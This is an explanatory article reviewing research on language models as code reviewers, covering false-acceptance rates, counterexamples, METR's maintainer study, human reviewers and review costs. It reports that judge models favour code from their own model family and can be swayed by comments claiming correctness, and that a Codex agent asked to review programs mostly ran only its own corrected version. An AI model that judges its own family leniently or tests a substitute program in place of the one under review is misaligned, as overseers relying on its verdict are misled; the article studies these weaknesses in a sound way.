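The faulty programs that matter most to a reviewer are those that earlier checks let through. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, collected 90 patches that agents had written for Django, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Using the stricter SWE-ABS tests and their own corrections, they classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models then reviewed every patch at three settings for effort. The models could read the repository and run code:

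| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | $0.095 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

These rates of false acceptance are far higher than Farrag's, but many of the "wrong" patches are debatable. Shen and colleagues had a model compare each failed test with the original issue. By its assessment, the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 patches and didn't require it for 32. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect. Some of those reviewers may have decided, reasonably, that the task didn't cover it. Another 106 reviews raised no concern.

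In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested language models as reviewers on 1,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project), each containing a bug that developers had later confirmed and fixed. Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of them, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6 a few months earlier. The models did considerably worse on a large company's private code, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and the benchmark doesn't check whether the others were real, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

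### Why a failing input is worth more than an opinion

If a reviewer says that the median function "mishandles some lists", the developer has to trust the reviewer or examine the code again. If the reviewer supplies the input [1,2,3,4], the developer can run the function, see that it returns 3, and work out the correct median by hand, without having to trust the reviewer.

Counterexamples can even show that a benchmark's verdict is wrong. Farrag found 79 programs that had passed an audit as correct but failed on valid inputs. One was meant to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. Farrag also compared the programs that reviewers had rejected with the reviewers' proposed fixes. In 64 cases the two gave different outputs on an input that the task allowed, and in 57 of those the fix's output matched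 the task.

A correct verdict is much weaker without a correct reason, because a reviewer that rejects most code will catch most errors by accident. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of Mahmud's faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

However, a proposed counterexample can have the wrong expected output, as about a quarter of the Auditor's tests did. Failing to find a counterexample also doesn't show that the program is correct. In *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025), the best models could solve nearly half of a set of programming problems but were much worse at finding inputs that broke subtly wrong solutions.

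A reviewer that can run code may still test the wrong program. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex agent 300 programs to review and permission to run them. It issued commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own corrected version of the program. It accepted no faulty programs and rejected 18.2% of the correct ones.

### When the judge makes the author's mistake

A model that misreads a task when it writes a program may misread it again when it judges the program, or may write a test that expects the wrong answer. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models judged test cases they had written, and most of their errors were wrong cases that they accepted. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models favoured their own objectively wrong answers mainly on tasks they did badly, where a second opinion would be most useful. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced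 this bias.

When a task description leaves out specialist knowledge, several reviews can miss the same error. In a small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a function for interpolating rates used the wrong method. All five reviews commented on whether the data was sorted, but none caught the wrong method, and all declared the function correct.

A judge from the same company as the model that wrote the code may also be too generous. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to answers from their own model families, after allowing for answer quality. That study wasn't specific to code. In Mahmud's study, two models judged other reviewers' explanations of faulty modules, and each was more generous when the explanation came from a model in its own family. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the difference was as much as 9 points. Those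 ratings were of explanations, so they don't establish how often a judge passes a faulty program because a model from its own family wrote it.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) reports that a separate checking model rescued 6 of 400 spreadsheet tasks, while a model checking its own work rescued 2. It is plausible that a separate checker does better, but these numbers are tiny and Dastidar's company sells the system.

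Judges also respond to features unrelated to correctness. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that they were more likely to accept wrong code if it had longer variable names, or comments describing it as correct or written by an expert. Adding `# handles odd and even lengths` to the faulty median function could therefore help it pass review. Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer agents, which sometimes relied on misleading comments or descriptions of a change instead of checking the code.

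### The METR maintainer study

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often a project's maintainers would accept patches from SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers of Python projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

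The maintainers worked in GitHub as usual and decided whether to accept each patch or request changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it. For the main comparison, METR counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. It checked this assumption on a small sample covering 27 issues and found one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their past decisions, so METR needed a baseline. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

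After this adjustment for the maintainers' strictness, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below their score on the automated tests. Without it, the difference was 34.9 points. Together, the two figures imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and 23% also satisfied the maintainers, or 33% after adjustment. About two in five of the passing patches would therefore fail review even after the adjustment, a share METR describes as roughly half.

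The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from 47 patches, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 80%. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that the maintainers judged human patches as harshly as generated ones.

These rejections are not all semantic errors. The maintainers gave one of three main reasons:

- **Core functionality:** the patch didn't resolve the issue, or it had bugs.
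- **Breaks other code:** the patch damaged something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch was verbose, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

Code quality matters to a project, but a verbose patch can still do what the issue asked. Only the other two reasons for rejection, failures of core functionality and damage to other code, describe programs that behave wrongly. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to failures of core functionality. A software executive observed in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that damage to other code was rarely the reason. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but had more patches rejected for functional failures,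 while Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality.

The share of passing patches with semantic errors is therefore lower than the headline figure. The 11% that Wang, Pradel and Liu reported and the 15% to 20% that SWE-ABS rejected are probably better estimates, although they cover other agents and more projects.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, the issues were old, and some maintainers may have recognised the human patches. The study covers three projects from one benchmark and uses one system for running the agents. Its newest model dates from 2025, and current models might do better.

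### How well people find errors

METR used the maintainers' decisions as the standard, so it couldn't measure how many errors the maintainers missed. Yang and colleagues' data allows a rough estimate, because human reviewers had caught about half of the confirmed bugs in it. The data excludes bugs that nobody ever found, and many of the projects' changes predate generated code. Claude Opus 5 listed 64.2% of the bugs that the reviewers had missed, so people and the agent together would have caught about 82% of the confirmed bugs.

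Combining review by language models and by people may be less effective in practice, because people react to the model's review. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers who received a model's review found a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and saved no time.

Believing that a model wrote code may make people look at it longer but not more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners reviewing Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages carried a label saying that a model had generated them. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at labelled passages, but their eye movements were no more detailed. Fourteen used the prompt printed in the label, and some of them treated it as a requirement to check the code against. Khojah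 and colleagues had planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many the participants found, so it's unclear whether participants caught more errors in the extra time.

### What review costs

Models can generate code faster than people can read it. Shen and colleagues cite data from more than 10,000 developers in which review time per pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. In another study they cite, projects that adopted the Cursor coding agent added 281% more lines of code in the first month, though the increase faded after two months.

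Model reviews are cheap by comparison. Each cost between a fraction of a cent and 12 cents in Shen and colleagues' experiment, and $2.97 on average for Opus 5 on Yang and colleagues' larger changes. Most of the remaining cost is for the time people spend on the results. Suppose a team receives 1,000 patches that have passed their tests, of which 167 are wrong, about the share that SWE-ABS finds for Django. At the rates in the table, Opus 5.5 at medium effort would review them all for about $95. It would reject 136 patches, 48 of them correct, and somebody would have to sort through them. It would also accept 79 wrong patches, which would make up 9% of the accepted patches, compared with 17% of all patches before the review.
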